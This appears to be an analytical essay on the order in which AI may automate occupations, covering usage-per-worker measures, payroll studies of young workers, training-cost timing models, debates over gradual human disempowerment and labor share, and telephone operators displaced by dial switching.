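Total use is a poor measure of exposure because occupations with more workers generate more of it. If every bookkeeping clerk and proofreader in the United States asked a model ten questions a week, the 1.4 million clerks would send 14 million questions and the 5,000 or so proofreaders would send about 50,000. Bookkeeping would look 280 times as exposed, although each person used AI equally. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that people debug software far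 more often than they negotiate circus contracts, so some tasks rarely appear in the data because people rarely do them.

A fairer measure is

use per worker = share of AI use ÷ share of employment

Dividing an occupation group's share of Claude use by its share of US jobs shows whether its use is above or below the average of 1. In its June usage report, Anthropic (2026) estimates that computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of Claude use, compared with 4% of US jobs, a ratio of about 7.5. Management makes up 4% of use and 7% of jobs, a ratio of about 0.6, even though general and operations managers have a larger wage bill than software developers. These ratios are rough because they compare worldwide use with US jobs.

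Adjusting for employment can also change how heavily a large occupational group appears to use AI. In August 2025, office and administrative tasks made up about 10% of use among companies that build Claude into their own software, the second-largest share of any category. But about 12% of US employees work in office and administrative jobs, so use per worker was slightly below average.

Dividing usage by employment causes a different problem for small occupations, because Anthropic matches conversations to tasks, not to the user's job. A shop owner who translates an email adds to the total for translators, and only 42% of the conversations that produced a translation were for work. Use per translator therefore looks high partly because many people who aren't translators use AI to translate.

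Anthropic's study of AI's effects on the labor market measures "coverage", the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks people already use Claude for at work. Fully automated use counts in full and assistance counts half. Coverage is highest for computer programmers, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and then data entry keyers, at 67%. The United States has about 2.7 million customer service representatives but fewer than 150,000 workers in each of the other two occupations, so coverage among these three doesn't follow headcount.

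Coverage is biased toward large occupations because it counts a task only if the task appears often enough in Claude's traffic. About 30% of workers have zero coverage. Most of the examples are physical jobs, such as cooks and bartenders, but a task that only a few thousand people perform could also miss the threshold, even if all of them used Claude for it. A correlation between coverage and occupation size would therefore be weak evidence that developers had favored large occupations.

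### ChatGPT and Copilot

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) corrects OpenAI's data for size by comparing each task's share of work-related ChatGPT use with its share of US working hours. A task that takes up 1% of working hours counts as fully "realized" if it accounts for at least 1% of use, and as half realized if it accounts for 0.5%. An occupation's realized exposure is the share of its working time that is both theoretically exposed and realized.

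Richmond sorts occupations into four groups by theoretical exposure, by whether the work needs a person for physical, legal or relational reasons, and by how much demand would grow if the work became cheaper. The last two are estimates from OpenAI's own models. The final column below is realized exposure divided by theoretical exposure.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Realized ÷ theoretical |
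|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Likely to grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Likely to reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

Richmond treats the heavier AI use in high-risk jobs as support for the framework. But realized exposure is roughly a quarter of theoretical exposure in every group, so most of the difference in use comes from differences in theoretical exposure. The need for a person and the growth in demand seem to explain little more.

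The measure behind the 23.8% compares shares, so it wouldn't change if everyone used ChatGPT twice as much for everything. It can show which occupations use AI more than others but not how much of their work AI has taken over, so the 23.8% doesn't mean that ChatGPT does nearly a quarter of the work in high-risk jobs. Richmond doesn't test whether larger occupations have higher realized exposure.

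In 2025, Microsoft researchers led by Kiran Tomlinson scored occupations using 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. Interpreters and translators, with about 52,000 US jobs, ranked first. Customer service representatives, who are more than fifty times as numerous, were also in the top ten. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists three very small occupations among the most exposed: mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders.

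### Companies use the costlier tasks more

Companies that build Claude into their software pay for each token, so some tasks cost them more than others. Appel and colleagues found that these companies used Claude more for the expensive tasks. Computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, but companies used Claude far more for computing. Across broad groups of occupations, a 1% higher cost per task went with about 3% more use. If running costs held back automation, we would expect companies to automate mostly the cheap tasks.

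This doesn't mean that companies like paying more. Programming is expensive because its inputs and outputs are long, and Claude is also good at it. When Appel and colleagues compared tasks of the same broad type for which people use Claude in similar ways, tasks that cost 1% more had 0.29% less use. At that rate, a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%.

The running cost *c* in the break-even model therefore seems small compared with what these tasks are worth. But the data cover only tasks that companies already pay for, so they leave out work that costs more to automate than it is worth. Kan and colleagues found many such tasks when they designed GDPx.

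Better-paid work also tends to use more computing. In Anthropic's June data, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. The pattern is loose, though. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. Where the pattern holds, it fits the idea that pay can matter more than headcount. But people also do more in conversations about better-paid work, which have about 1.5 times as many turns in the best-paid third of occupations as in the lowest-paid third. That looks more like assistance than replacement.

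Supplying AI with information may be a bigger obstacle than price. Appel and colleagues found that a 1% longer input was associated with only 0.38% more output, so companies have to supply disproportionately more information for complex work. A programming project usually has its files in one place, while a sales strategy may depend on what several account managers remember about a customer. Each employer has to collect that information for itself.

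### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed employment evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these clients, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou's exposure scores.

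Total employment at these firms rose about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%. The large difference is among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, their employment in exposed occupations is lower by

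1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

Older workers show no comparable gap. An earlier version of the study reported that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak.

The gap comes from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), interviewees at 58 companies that use Claude similarly described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

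According to Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, employment growth in exposed occupations has since slowed to 0.1% in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ranked occupations by Claude use per worker. Young workers again did worse where use was higher, but the type of use seems to matter more than the amount. When the researchers entered three usage measures together, only automation clearly predicted the decline. Occupations one standard deviation higher in automated use had about 10% lower growth in young employment. The estimate for total use per worker was about 3% and not statistically significant.

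The study also offers some evidence that codifiability matters. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, such as law and mathematics, while experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, which is unsurprising because required schooling is a large part of the researchers' measure of codified knowledge.

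None of these estimates tests the effect of an occupation's size. The main regressions control for education, remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, but not for headcount or the wage bill. They also weight occupations by employment, so the estimates mostly describe large occupations and would hardly have changed if a small one, such as proofreading, had disappeared.

### Is AI the cause?

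Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the 19% gap, and some of their checks weaken the case that it did. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates halves this to 9 points. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the adjustment cuts the estimate from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

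Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. Their position relative to the least exposed jobs improved by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since worsened by about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain this way, and the decline has continued long after the early gains disappeared.

The pattern is much weaker in a national survey, the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points there and 13 points in the ADP data.

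Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and in earlier recessions. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries was about 16% lower than the changes in the other groups would imply. The same calculation gives declines of about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–09 recession, both long before generative AI chatbots were available.

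In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, while this time their employment seems to have held up. But those episodes show that a general hiring slump can produce much of the pattern. Meng and Chen's estimate from a household survey is also fragile, falling from about 12% to 2% when each combination of occupation, state and month gets equal weight.

Unemployment figures show little sign of displacement. Anthropic's labor market study found no difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers, and could have detected one of about one percentage point. It also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a barely statistically significant result. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June to August 2026, when new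 graduates were searching for work. Unemployment among these graduates didn't rise significantly relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the count included everyone who said they wanted a job.

AI's effects could also show up in pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations and found slower real wage growth where Claude use was high, but no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with young workers' employment diverging and base pay hardly affected. Their payroll study is more convincing on pay because it observes individual workers' salaries, though it leaves out bonuses and other extras.

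### Looking inside firms

Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations can't separate the effect of AI from other influences on office jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses résumés to identify which firms had employees building AI applications between 2010 and 2023, and what those applications did. These data make it possible to compare occupations within one firm, and the same occupation in different firms.

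Because firms that adopt AI may be growing anyway, Hampole and colleagues predicted each firm's adoption from the growth of AI staff at the companies it usually hires from. When AI's average overlap with an occupation's tasks was one standard deviation higher, the occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14%. When the overlap was concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 8%. For example, a customer service chatbot affects most of what an agent does, while a system that files expense reports leaves people free to do the rest of their job.

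Where AI affected a task, the firm's later job postings for that occupation also put about 4.5% less emphasis on the related skills. But firms using AI grew faster, and overall the most exposed occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. Hampole and colleagues attribute about 14% of the variation in occupations' employment growth to AI. Their data mostly predate generative AI.

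To measure the effects of AI chatbots, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Meng and Chen note that a 2026 version of the study also finds no decline among early-career workers that is specific to workplaces that adopted AI. Because no occupation showed a significant effect, we can't tell from these results whether large occupations are affected first, but they suggest that widespread use can come well before job losses.

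### Twelve occupations

The table below lists each occupation's size, the feasibility of automating it, and the best available signs of displacement. Jobs, pay and wage bills are rounded from Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys for 2023 to 2025. Plain numbers in the feasibility column are scores out of 100 on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of how well AI could learn the work by practicing. The other entries in that column come from different measures, so it can distinguish high feasibility from low but can't rank the occupations.

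| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay | Wage bill | Feasibility | Evidence of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1.7 million | $147,000 | $250 billion | High (computing jobs average 94% on Eloundou's measure) | Employment at ages 22–25 fell nearly 20% by July 2025 |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4 million | $35,000 | $140 billion | Low (mostly physical) | None; employment is growing |
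| Customer service representatives | 2.7 million | $45,000 | $120 billion | High (second-highest Claude coverage) | Weaker employment of young workers |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.4 million | $53,000 | $74 billion | 62 | Projected to fall 6% by 2035 |
| Fast food cooks | 640,000 | $32,000 | $21 billion | Low (cooks have no Claude coverage) | None clearly due to AI |
| Dishwashers | 450,000 | $34,000 | $15 billion | 0 | Fell 8% in 2019–24, probably for other reasons |
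| Computer programmers | 120,000 | $105,000 | $13 billion | High (75% Claude coverage) | Falling since before ChatGPT |
| Data entry keyers | 140,000 | $40,000 | $6 billion | 71 | Falling since before ChatGPT |
| Writers and authors | 49,000 | $87,000 | $4 billion | High (near the top of Microsoft's list) | None; employment rose 4% in 2019–24 |
| Interpreters and translators | 52,000 | $65,000 | $3 billion | High (top of Microsoft's list) | Slower growth where machine translation spread |
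| Court reporters | 15,000 | $70,000 | $1 billion | High (on Chandar's list) | None clear |
| Proofreaders | 5,000 | $50,000 | $0.3 billion | 69 | Fell 33% in 2019–24 |

Home care has the second-largest wage bill in the table but shows no sign of displacement, so a large wage bill isn't enough to get an occupation automated if AI can't do the work. The useful comparison is among the nine occupations that people do mainly with words, numbers or code.

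Proofreaders lost a third of their jobs while total employment of software developers held up, and the clearest losses among developers are confined to the youngest. The timing model would predict the opposite order if training cost the same for each occupation and that cost halved every year. The wage bill for developers is more than 800 times that for proofreaders, so proofreaders would be automated nearly ten years later. Writers and translators are about equally numerous, but only translators show signs of displacement. Once physical work is set aside, the table shows little additional effect of size.

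These twelve hand-picked occupations can't settle whether occupation size matters, though, and the evidence in the last column ranges from payroll records to projections. Proofreaders were losing work to spelling checkers and shrinking newspapers long before language models. Survey estimates for an occupation of 5,000 people are also imprecise. Court reporters may have kept their jobs because, as Richmond notes, most jurisdictions still require a person to certify each transcript, however good the software is.

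The occupational categories may also be too narrow, because an AI developer can sell one skill across many occupations. A system that learns to write code can serve both programmers and software developers, and correcting text is part of nearly every office job. The wage bill prediction could still hold if it is about kinds of work instead of occupations. But forecasters would have to define those kinds of work in advance. Otherwise they could explain any early automation of a small occupation by assigning it to a larger market.

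### Translators

Translators fit the wage bill prediction worst. Their US wage bill is about a fortieth of that of customer service representatives, so if training costs were the same for both occupations and halved every year, translators should have been automated about five years later. Instead, Google began offering free machine translation in 2006, and it became usable long before any chatbot could handle a customer's complaint.

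In 2025 Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labor markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. The number of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that the country would otherwise have added about 28,000 more translator jobs. That is large relative to the 52,000 that exist, but it represents forgone growth rather than a collapse of the occupation. Areas that adopted Google Translate quickly may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure.

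The availability of training data explains much of the timing. Governments, courts and international bodies have published the same documents in several languages for decades, which gave developers millions of sentences paired with professional translations. Little of what customer service representatives say to callers is public. Codifiability is a less obvious explanation, because a sentence can have many good translations and no simple test proves one correct. But developers can still get a useful score by comparing a model's translation with a professional's.

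The American wage bill was also the wrong measure of the market. Translation software can serve any country, and most people who use it to read a menu or a foreign website would never have hired a translator. Google could pay for the training with money from advertising and other business instead of translators' former wages. The translation example therefore doesn't rule out an effect of market size, but it shows that existing workers' wages can badly understate what a system is worth, especially when the price of the work had kept most potential customers away.

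Transfer has since lowered the cost further, because general language models learn to translate as a by-product of pretraining on text in many languages. Developers therefore need to spend little extra to keep competing with translators. The remaining work, such as interpreting in a hospital or taking responsibility for a contract, depends more on presence and accountability than on translating.

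### Do large employers use AI more?

If connecting records and reorganizing work cost each employer enough, large employers should adopt AI before small ones. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services. Appel and colleagues report that the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in fall 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025.

Kathryn Bonney and colleagues analyzed the survey's answers by employer size for September 2023 to February 2024. Large firms used AI more, but use didn't rise at every step up in size. This is consistent with some uses of AI costing much more than others. Any small business can buy a chatbot subscription, but building AI into a company's own systems takes staff and money that mostly large firms have. Hampole and colleagues, who looked for firms with employees building AI applications, also found that the heaviest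 users tended to be larger, more productive and higher-paying.

A firm's industry seems to matter more than its size in whether it uses AI. In August 2025, one in four firms in the information sector used AI, about ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. A small software company is probably more likely to use AI than a large restaurant chain, because more of its work is done on a computer.

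Employer size might also help explain why young workers' losses look so much bigger in ADP's data than in the American Community Survey. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and includes very few with under ten employees, so it would show a change in hiring sooner if large employers made it first. But the sample also overrepresents exposed occupations and includes only firms that survived the whole period, so the employer-size explanation remains a guess until someone compares large and small firms directly.

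### What else large occupations have in common

Even a strong correlation between occupation size and automation would be hard to interpret, because large occupations may be easier to automate for other reasons. They usually produce more records. Employers with many people in the same job also tend to standardize it with scripts, forms and performance targets, which makes the results easier to check. Software companies have already built tools for the largest office jobs, so an AI system can plug into an existing program.

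Customer service has all of these features. Call centers record conversations, give staff scripts, and track complaints in a database. If AI displaces customer service representatives early, the cause could be their $120 billion wage bill, the recordings, the scripts, or the database. The wage bill may also have led employers to create the other three, because they had more to gain from organizing the work of 2.7 million people. In that case, a regression that controls for records and standardization would understate the effect of size.

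A direct test would check whether AI use per worker is higher in larger occupations than in smaller ones that score alike on feasibility and records. Calculating use per worker means dividing by headcount, so if a survey counts too few court reporters, their occupation will look both smaller and more heavily automated than it is. Such errors are worst in the smallest occupations and would make size seem less important than it is. Using one year's survey to measure size and another year's to calculate use per worker would remove most of the problem.

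## What the ordering means for forecasts of economic disempowerment

People who lose their jobs to AI don't necessarily lose power, since they may still have savings, votes and a government that supports them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these might not be enough. It describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize it, because institutions would no longer need human labor.

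### How work gives people influence

Kulveit and colleagues think companies and governments serve people fairly well today, for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers, and they need customers, who mostly earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator needs some people's support. This dependence may protect people more than voting does, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

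AI could weaken both protections. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. AI systems that replaced soldiers and police officers might also carry out orders that some of them would have refused.

These losses could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of their profits to lobby against laws that would slow automation. Redistribution may only move the problem, because people would then rely on payments from a government that no longer needs them.

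Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, while they control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Job losses alone wouldn't produce the absolute version, because AI systems would also have to command resources for purposes other than people's own.

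### Would people still own the machines?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that human wages would disappear but points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, and governments could tax any surplus. Davidson therefore expects a small group of people to end up with power. If developers can make AI do what people want, he guesses that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

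Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxes work only if the state enforces them, so people who live on them would rely more on the state. Davidson answered that they already rely on it completely. Another commenter, writing on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If wages disappeared, almost everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

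Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership guarantees control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. One reader objected that kings lost their power through revolutions and the threat of them, so they are a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed.

Davidson and Kulveit disagree about who would gain power, but the result would be similar for most workers. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own capital. Everyone else would lose most of their economic power along with their wages, so the timing of job losses matters whichever of them is right.

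In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the scenario for leaving out conflict and organized resistance. It includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, although people who see their position deteriorating usually fight back. They may also act before the threat arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring down a sound one. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition between companies and between states to overcome it. The strength of the resistance would depend partly on how many people lost work at once, and therefore on the order in which occupations are automated.

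### Half of all pay is in fifty occupations

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey for May 2025, US employees earned about $10.85 trillion a year. By a rough count, the 50 occupations with the largest wage bills account for about half of this, the largest 100 for about two-thirds, and the other 730 or so for the rest.

If AI took over occupations strictly in order of their wage bills, largest first, the first 50 would be 6% of all occupations but account for half of all pay. Counting automated occupations would therefore badly underestimate how much income workers had lost. The early losses would also affect millions of voters, which makes the organized resistance that Jedlička expects more likely.

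Automation won't follow that order exactly, because the 50 largest occupations include nurses, home health aides and janitors, whose work is largely physical. Software alone could more plausibly automate jobs in the six broad groups that mostly work at desks: management, business and finance, computing, engineering, law, and office support. These groups make up 31% of US employees but earn 43% of the pay.

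Somewhat more than half of all occupations have fewer than 61,000 employees, the break-even scale for a $1 billion training cost in the earlier example. Most of these are far smaller, and together they employ fewer than one in ten workers. If training costs stayed that high forever, people would keep most of the occupations but only a small share of the jobs. High fixed costs therefore do little to protect workers as a whole, even if they protect court reporters or actuaries for a long time.

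### If training stays expensive, or suddenly gets cheap

The table uses the timing formula to estimate how long smaller occupations might last after AI takes over the work of general and operations managers, who have the largest wage bill at $473 billion. These estimates assume that training AI costs the same for every occupation and that AI can do the same share of the work in each.

| Wage bill | Cost falls 10% a year | Cost halves every year | Cost falls 90% a year |
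|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (near the 50th largest) | 21 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| $3.7 billion (61,000 workers earning $60,000) | 46 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| $18 million (farm labor contractors) | 97 years | 15 years | 4 years |

Training costs might fall by only 10% a year if developers still have to pay lawyers and accountants to write and check practice tasks. Automating the 50 largest occupations would then take two decades, and many people in small occupations could retire before their jobs are automated.

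Training costs could fall by 90% a year if AI systems learned to build the training environments, write the tasks and close the loopholes in the graders. That would also remove the shortage of engineers that might otherwise delay the automation of small occupations. The smallest occupation would then be automated less than four years after the 50th-largest.

The most misleading case is a slow decline in costs followed by a fast one. Suppose costs fall by 10% a year for a decade after AI takes over the managers' work. At that rate, an occupation with a hundredth of the managers' wage bill would appear to have another 34 years before it was automated. If costs then started falling by 90% a year, they would be low enough to automate it after about a year and a half, although developers might wait another year or so for training to get cheaper. A decade of slow automation would be poor evidence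 that the remaining jobs were safe.

Davidson argues that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have AI to help. That is reasonable if training costs fall slowly. If they collapse, governments may have only a few years between the first large income losses and the disappearance of the jobs that displaced workers had moved into.

Developers already generate some practice tasks automatically but still pay experts for many others, so current practice doesn't show which path is more likely. If training for one occupation carried over broadly to others, automation would come sooner on either path. But even free training wouldn't automate everything, because some work requires a physical body or a licensed person, or would cost more to do with AI than it is worth.

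Small occupations could also shrink before AI can do their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and employers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have. A student who expects court reporting to disappear in ten years has little reason to spend years learning it, so the occupation could shrink even if that expectation is wrong.

### Can the remaining jobs keep wages up?

Average pay depends on labor's share of national income and on the size of that income:

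average pay = labor share × national income ÷ number of workers

If labor's share falls from 60% to 50%, average pay still rises as long as income per worker grows by more than 20%. A fall from 20% to 10% requires income per worker to double to keep average pay from falling, and a fall from 10% to 1% requires a tenfold increase. Automation can therefore raise wages for a long time and then cause them to collapse.

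In a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI takes over increasingly complex tasks. If the complexity of human work has no upper limit and enough of that work is very complex, people always have something left to do and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse once AI reaches it. They can fall sooner if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates a need for them elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by these simulations, that shows wages growing at first but collapsing before AI can do every task.

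In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment in computing allows AI to do a larger share of tasks, while the tasks that still need people limit how much the economy can produce. The scarcity of human labor for those tasks supports wages until AI can do nearly everything. GATE has more than forty parameters, and Epoch's Anson Ho says some of its features make the simulation especially unstable, so it is more useful for exploring how these forces interact than for predicting when wages will fall.

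*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about the next stage. In its model, average wages peak at a labor share that depends on how much capital the economy has per worker. While labor's actual share is above that level, more automation raises average wages. The paper estimates that this is still the case, though it warns that some workers could lose and that inequality would rise. The result is compatible with a later collapse, because automation that pushed the labor share below the wage-maximizing level would reduce average wages.

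*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) conflicts more fundamentally with the collapse scenario. Its results depend on σ, which here measures how easily AI can substitute for labor, and on α, the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. More AI reduces labor's share of income if σ is greater than 1, but it raises wages as long as σ is less than 1/α. If α is one-third, wages rise while the labor share falls for any σ between 1 and 3. There is no collapse in this range because AI never becomes a perfect substitute for people. The forecasters disagree about whether it eventually will, and the model can't settle that question.

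None of these results depends on a separate training cost for each occupation, but adding one changes which jobs are left at the end. In Korinek and Suh's model, people keep the most complex tasks, which few displaced workers could learn quickly. If training costs determine the order, people would also keep some simple tasks that are too rare to be worth automating, and displaced workers could move into those much more easily. If a tenth of all other workers moved into the occupations with fewer than 61,000 employees, the workforce in those occupations would roughly double or more. Wages there would probably fall, except where licensing or long training kept newcomers out.

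Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* how the remaining work can instead become more valuable. If a job consists of several essential tasks, doing one of them badly reduces the value of the rest. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can spend more time on strategy, so her advice improves and more clients may want it. But if clients don't want more legal work, firms will employ fewer lawyers.

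Ho expects something similar in his own job. Epoch's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If AI becomes better at that, the hard part will be asking good follow-up questions. He expects such bottlenecks to keep shifting to other tasks for some years but eventually to disappear.

A bottleneck can make the last workers rich, but Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that high pay also makes the remaining work more attractive to automate. In the timing formula, if running costs are negligible, doubling pay brings automation forward by one year when training costs halve every year, and by 6.6 years when they fall by 10% a year.

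### What the labor share shows

The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the first full year below half since 1929.

Other measures give higher figures. Kulveit and colleagues describe the labor share as stable at around 60% of GDP for over a century. *Resolving the automation paradox* cites Bureau of Labor Statistics data showing a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. The Bureau's measure also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, so the difference between 58.4% and 49.6% doesn't mean labor lost nearly nine points in seven years.

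The 2026 figure shows that employees receive an unusually small share of national income, but it doesn't show that AI is the reason. Most of the fall in the Bureau's measure came before generative AI existed, and *What is Work For?* (2026) cites evidence that earlier periods of technological progress also reduced labor's share of income. A falling share also doesn't mean that pay is falling.

The labor share is also too broad a measure to show which occupations AI is replacing. Bookkeeping clerks earn about 0.7% of all US wages. If they all lost their jobs and never worked again, and nothing else changed, the 49.6% labor share would fall by only about a third of a percentage point. The Bureau's measure fell by nearly that much in an average year between 1987 and 2019, so a large occupation could disappear without a noticeable break in the trend.

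Labor income also includes the pay of chief executives, who average $269,630 a year in the Bureau's survey. If their pay rose enough, the labor share could hold steady while most workers received a smaller share of income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from both labor and capital, which would at least show how much production had moved to AI.

### Income, bargaining power and political influence

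People in the jobs that remain may have a good income without much bargaining power, or a lot of bargaining power without political influence. For example, the 5,150 nuclear reactor operators in the United States earn $121,380 on average. They would have a strong bargaining position as long as nobody could replace them, because a walkout could shut down power plants, but they are too few to decide a national election.

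Home health and personal care aides are in nearly the opposite position. There are 4.3 million of them, enough to matter in an election, but they earn only $36,120 on average. If people displaced from office jobs applied for this work, employers would have even less reason to raise pay. Someone who lives on dividends or a government benefit may be better off than either group but has no labor to withhold.

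Workers can also lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. Gans notes that once a firm can credibly automate a whole job, it has a better alternative to employing the worker, even if her work has become more valuable. She might accept a pay cut to keep the firm from switching. Employment and usage data would then show no automation, although AI had already changed what she could demand.

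An occupation's wage bill is a poor guide to its political importance. The country's 24,030 judges and magistrates earn about $3.5 billion in total, less than a twentieth of what bookkeeping clerks earn. A developer interested only in profit would have little reason to automate their work early. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments may want AI officials because they don't challenge authority or build up power of their own. A government with that motive might pay to replace judges, tax examiners or police officers even if the savings in wages never covered the cost. People could then lose important checks on the state while most of them still had jobs.

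## What the ordering means for policy

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that many existing operators suffered lasting losses, while younger women who could no longer get these jobs mostly found other work.

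### What happened to the operators

AT&T introduced dial service in different cities at different times, which gave Feigenbaum and Gross something close to an experiment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. They compare 261 cities that switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that hadn't, all with no more than 100,000 people in 1920.

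Following individual women was harder because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch to find the same woman in two censuses ten years apart. They compared each operator with working women of similar age, background and family situation in her neighborhood, then checked whether operators fared worse in cities that had switched.

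The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80% when a city switched. A decade later, women who had been operators there were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be in the job. Those over 25 lost the most, and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Operators of any age who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected. That figure is based on typical pay in each occupation, so it doesn't reflect cases where a woman earned less than her new colleagues. In a 1933 government report, 51 of 78 displaced operators had found work a year later, many of them at lower pay and after a period of unemployment.

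Young women who entered the labor market after the switch were about as likely to work as those in similar cities that still had operators. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or waitresses, who earned less. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had never employed secretaries before, so employers seem to have found new jobs for women the telephone company no longer hired.

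The estimates for younger women are imprecise. The operator jobs that disappeared had employed about 0.7% of all young women in these cities. The estimated change in young women's overall employment is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of more than 0.8 percentage points, so the data can't quite rule out one extra woman without work for every job lost. They also can't rule out a 10% fall in wages. In cities where the Great Depression was most severe at first, young women's employment did fall after the switch, which suggests that displaced workers depend on other employers having enough business to hire them.

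The comparison may also be too optimistic about AI. Mechanical switching didn't automate the office jobs that would-be operators took instead, but AI may take over secretarial work, bookkeeping and customer service at about the same time. Feigenbaum and Gross expect most automation today to arrive more gradually than it did at telephone exchanges, which converted overnight. This would give young people time to choose other careers. That seems plausible unless the cost of training AI falls sharply.

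### Which warning signs to watch

Telephone companies told the public when a city would switch to dial service, but nobody can announce a date when AI will automate bookkeeping. Some governments have therefore started asking employers to report when AI has replaced workers.

New York added a question about AI to its mass layoff notices in 2025. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that no employer cited AI in the following year. Connecticut has required its notices to address AI since October 2026. California's Senate Bill 951, signed in September, takes effect in July 2027 and requires the state to publish quarterly totals. It applies when automation "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

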